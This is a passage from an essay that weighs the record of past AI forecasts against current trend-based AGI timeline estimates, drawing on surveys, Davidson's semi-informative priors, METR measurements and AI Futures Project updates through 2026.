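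If the experts had known something useful about the date, they would probably have agreed with each other more than outsiders did, but they didn't. Armstrong and his colleagues thought this was predictable. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but nobody forecasting AGI has had that kind of practice.

Armstrong and colleagues also examined several famous predictions in detail. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed a summer meeting at Dartmouth. They thought ten people working for two months could make "a significant advance" on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal careful and well organised, and the four had as much relevant experience as anyone alive. Their forecast would have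 seemed the most reliable available, but it was badly wrong. Ten years later Dreyfus, an outsider, made much more accurate predictions.

This weakens the argument that a short timeline is credible because the forecaster is an expert. But one outsider who forecast well is weak evidence that outsiders in general do better, and Armstrong and his colleagues did not claim that they do.

A survey avoids some of the problems of relying on famous cases. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. It asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Michie printed the answers only as a graph, but Muehlhauser gives the percentages:

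| Expected wait | Dates | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---:|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

Nearly six in ten therefore expected human-level AI by 2022 and were too optimistic. The poll took place five years after the deadline for the four forecasts, so the field as a whole had still not become cautious enough. But only about a quarter expected human-level AI within 20 years, as Simon had in 1960. Respondents do not seem to have been asked how confident they were, so someone who chose "20 to 50 years" may have been almost as ready to choose a later date.

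Muehlhauser's review of old forecasts and histories of AI partly supports the argument. He concluded that the early hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good, for example, repeatedly forecast that advanced AI was roughly 15 to 25 years away. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems in science, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

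But some of the most quoted evidence is unreliable. The 1970 *Life* article that Dreyfus answered reported that Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The same article claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months by itself, though the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

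Muehlhauser also doubts that the AI boom of the early 1980s was a second wave of predictions about human-level AI. Companies were mostly excited about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. If he is right, people who say that experts have repeatedly promised AGI are partly counting promises about expert systems.

### How much one failure should count

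A simple calculation shows how a failed forecast bears on a new one. The numbers here are invented, but they make the assumptions visible.

Suppose a method of forecasting AI is either good or poor, and that the two are equally likely. Ten-year forecasts made by a good method come true 70 per cent of the time, and those made by a poor method come true 10 per cent of the time. Before anyone has seen a result, a forecast has this chance of coming true:

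0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40 per cent

Now one forecast fails. A good method produces a failure 30 per cent of the time and a poor one 90 per cent of the time, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the method is good falls to:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25 per cent

The chance that the next forecast by the same method is right is then 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1, which is also 25 per cent. A second failure would lower it to 16 per cent and a third to about 12. More failures would never take it below 10 per cent, because even a poor method is right that often. A bad record can therefore make a forecast nearly worthless as evidence without making it evidence that AGI is far off.

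The four forecasts of 1957 should not count as four separate failures when judging short AGI timelines, because Simon based them on the same few programs and the same rapid early progress. If he was wrong about how far that progress would continue, several of the forecasts were likely to fail together.

A new forecast may also use a different method. Let s be the probability that it shares whatever made the old method good or poor. If it does, its chance of coming true is 25 per cent. If it does not, the old failure is irrelevant and the chance stays at 40 per cent. The overall chance is therefore:

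0.25s + 0.40(1 − s) = 0.40 − 0.15s

| Probability of a shared method (s) | Chance that the new forecast comes true |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 32.5% |
| 0.2 | 37% |
| 0 | 40% |

Disagreements about the lesson of 1957 are largely disagreements about s. If Simon went wrong because he had almost no data, his mistake gives little reason to doubt forecasters who have good data. If he went wrong because researchers get carried away by progress in their own field, better data may not help much, and s should be high. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

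### Starting from decades without AGI

Someone who ignores the forecasters still needs a starting estimate. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, proposed asking how likely AGI in the years ahead should seem to a person who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year, this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, and hears nothing else. By AGI, Davidson means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

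Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The oldest way to estimate such a chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of getting through all 16 years to 2036 without AGI is:

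65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80 per cent

That leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance in the first ten, which is more optimistic than even Simon was.

Davidson therefore starts with a much lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/N, the yearly chance in his preferred version falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. To choose N, he looked at how long other ambitious projects had taken, including 11 major achievements in science and technology that took a median of 75 years. He settled on 1/300 as his central guess, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. With that central guess, the yearly chance after 64 failures is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4 per cent.

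In this example, 64 years of failure cut the yearly chance by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries has no reason to be surprised that it didn't arrive in the first six decades. So Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence against building it soon. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5 per cent must be relying mainly on a belief that AGI was extremely hard from the start.

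Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for trials, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960 and they use vastly more computing power. The central estimate for 2036 rises to 8 per cent if each trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, and to 15 per cent if each is a fixed percentage increase in computing power. Davidson's weighted average of the different versions was 8 per cent, and he found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

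The weakest part of the method is the chance of success assigned to the first year. It matters more than any other input, and Davidson had to choose it largely by judgement. One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" at AGI. Davidson admits that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He tried some models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and they gave similar results after a few decades.

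The method also leaves out, by design, how capable AI has become and how fast it is improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the omission probably makes them too low, because general-purpose models now settle open problems across mathematics. A person who came out of isolation and learned this would have good reason to raise the estimate.

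### Selected failures and mistaken sceptics

The strength of the argument from failed forecasts also depends on which forecasts people remember. Writers who want to warn against optimism tend to quote the most embarrassing ones. According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early AI papers did not predict how fast the field would move, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to say so.

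Collections of forecasts have a similar problem. Muehlhauser examined 65 dated forecasts and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. His collection came from the same institute as the one Armstrong and his colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

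The optimists did not persuade everyone at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Laboratories, described the limits of existing programs and admitted that he was not an expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce answered that these were nice bets, but asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

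Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have sided with Pierce and with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field in the early 1960s. On the same panel, Shannon said that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer. But Mitchell quotes Shannon in 1961 "confidently" expecting something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. People can quote sober remarks as selectively as wild ones, and it is easy to pick out the sensible sceptics once we know how things turned out.

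Sceptics have made mistakes too. Levy dismissed the idea of an electronic world champion in 1973 but changed his mind within six years, and Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest one reason why predicted dates for AGI are so unreliable. They distinguish "grind", where steady work brings fairly predictable results, from "insight", where progress depends on new ideas that nobody can schedule. They give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that requires insight, and ask how anyone could predict when it will be solved.

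If AGI needs insights of this kind, it could also come much sooner or much later than people expect. The mistakes in both directions are a good reason to give a wide range of dates rather than simply add 30 years to a confident forecast.

### Measured trends and their limits

Simon had no measured trend to extend to 1967, but today's forecasters have several. One comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

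In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the historical doubling time of this horizon at about 210 days. It had fallen to 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A doubling time of 210 days makes the horizon about 3.3 times as long each year, and one of 135 days makes it about 6.5 times as long. One can dispute what these figures mean, but they show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, which nobody could have determined for chess programs in 1957.

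Even a measured trend can slow or stop. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected computing power for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI did more of the research itself.

It can also be hard to know how far the trend has to go. Chess had a clear target because the champion and, eventually, the programs had ratings, but AGI has no agreed score. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered a narrower goal, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than do without it. They acknowledged that they did not know what time horizon this would require, or whether any finite one would be enough.

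Reaching a target can mislead people too. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought anyone who understood great chess would have penetrated to "the core of human intellectual behavior". If they had been right, AGI should have followed soon after Deep Blue beat the world champion, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

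The same objection applies to modern tests. Mitchell points out that programs beat people on tests with names such as "reading comprehension" partly by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a program has the general ability the test is named after.

This objection is weaker now than it was after Deep Blue. IBM built that machine only to play chess, whereas one model can now write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems in fields its makers never singled out. But a model can be good at many tasks with clear answers and still be much worse at work whose results are hard to check. A forecaster who extrapolates from tasks with clear answers to all intellectual work is reasoning rather as Simon did when he extrapolated from beginners' chess to the championship.

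### The forecasts of 2026

METR's most important evidence in 2026 came from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which it tried to measure how much AI was then speeding up AI research at one leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks inside the company. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

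They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. The main measurement, an index combining many tests, gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4.

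METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

Five days later, forecasters at the AI Futures Project used these figures to shorten their timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

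From METR's figures, they estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One way to get this number is to take 80 per cent of a doubling on a multiplying scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. They then used several methods to forecast the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement in research, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
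| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

These dates confirm each other less than their closeness may suggest, because most of the methods use the recent speed-up at one company or the reports of its staff. An error in either would affect several of the methods at once.

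The last method also takes the estimate of 1.7 as given. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive version of the model. With a disagreement this strong, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. If Anthropic's overall pace had risen by a factor of 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising, the same arithmetic would put AI's contribution at only about 1.2.

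The group's forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were later. That December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presented a new model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. About three months later, Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

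Large swings like these are a reason not to rely heavily on any one date. But they also show the forecasters responding to evidence, and the group checks its predictions before the forecast period ends. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and found that progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted. By July, with more data, the estimate was closer to 75 per cent. Simon and Newell made no predictions for 1959 or 1962 that they could have checked to learn early on that they were behind.

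Mitchell reports that in surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018, the median prediction was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2060, though individual answers varied widely. An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 would arrive more than a decade before the start of that range.

Much of the gap may come from timing, because those researchers answered years before METR's assessment, when models couldn't do most of what they do now. A survey has the advantage of combining many separate judgements, whereas Simon and Newell were two close colleagues. But its respondents are still judging their own field, and the long history of poor AI forecasts gives no special reason to trust a late date over an early one.

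Some forecasts about AI research could show which side is closer to right without waiting for AGI. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. They then estimated the chance that AI progress would more than triple in speed. If AI reaches that level, people can compare these estimates with what happens next.
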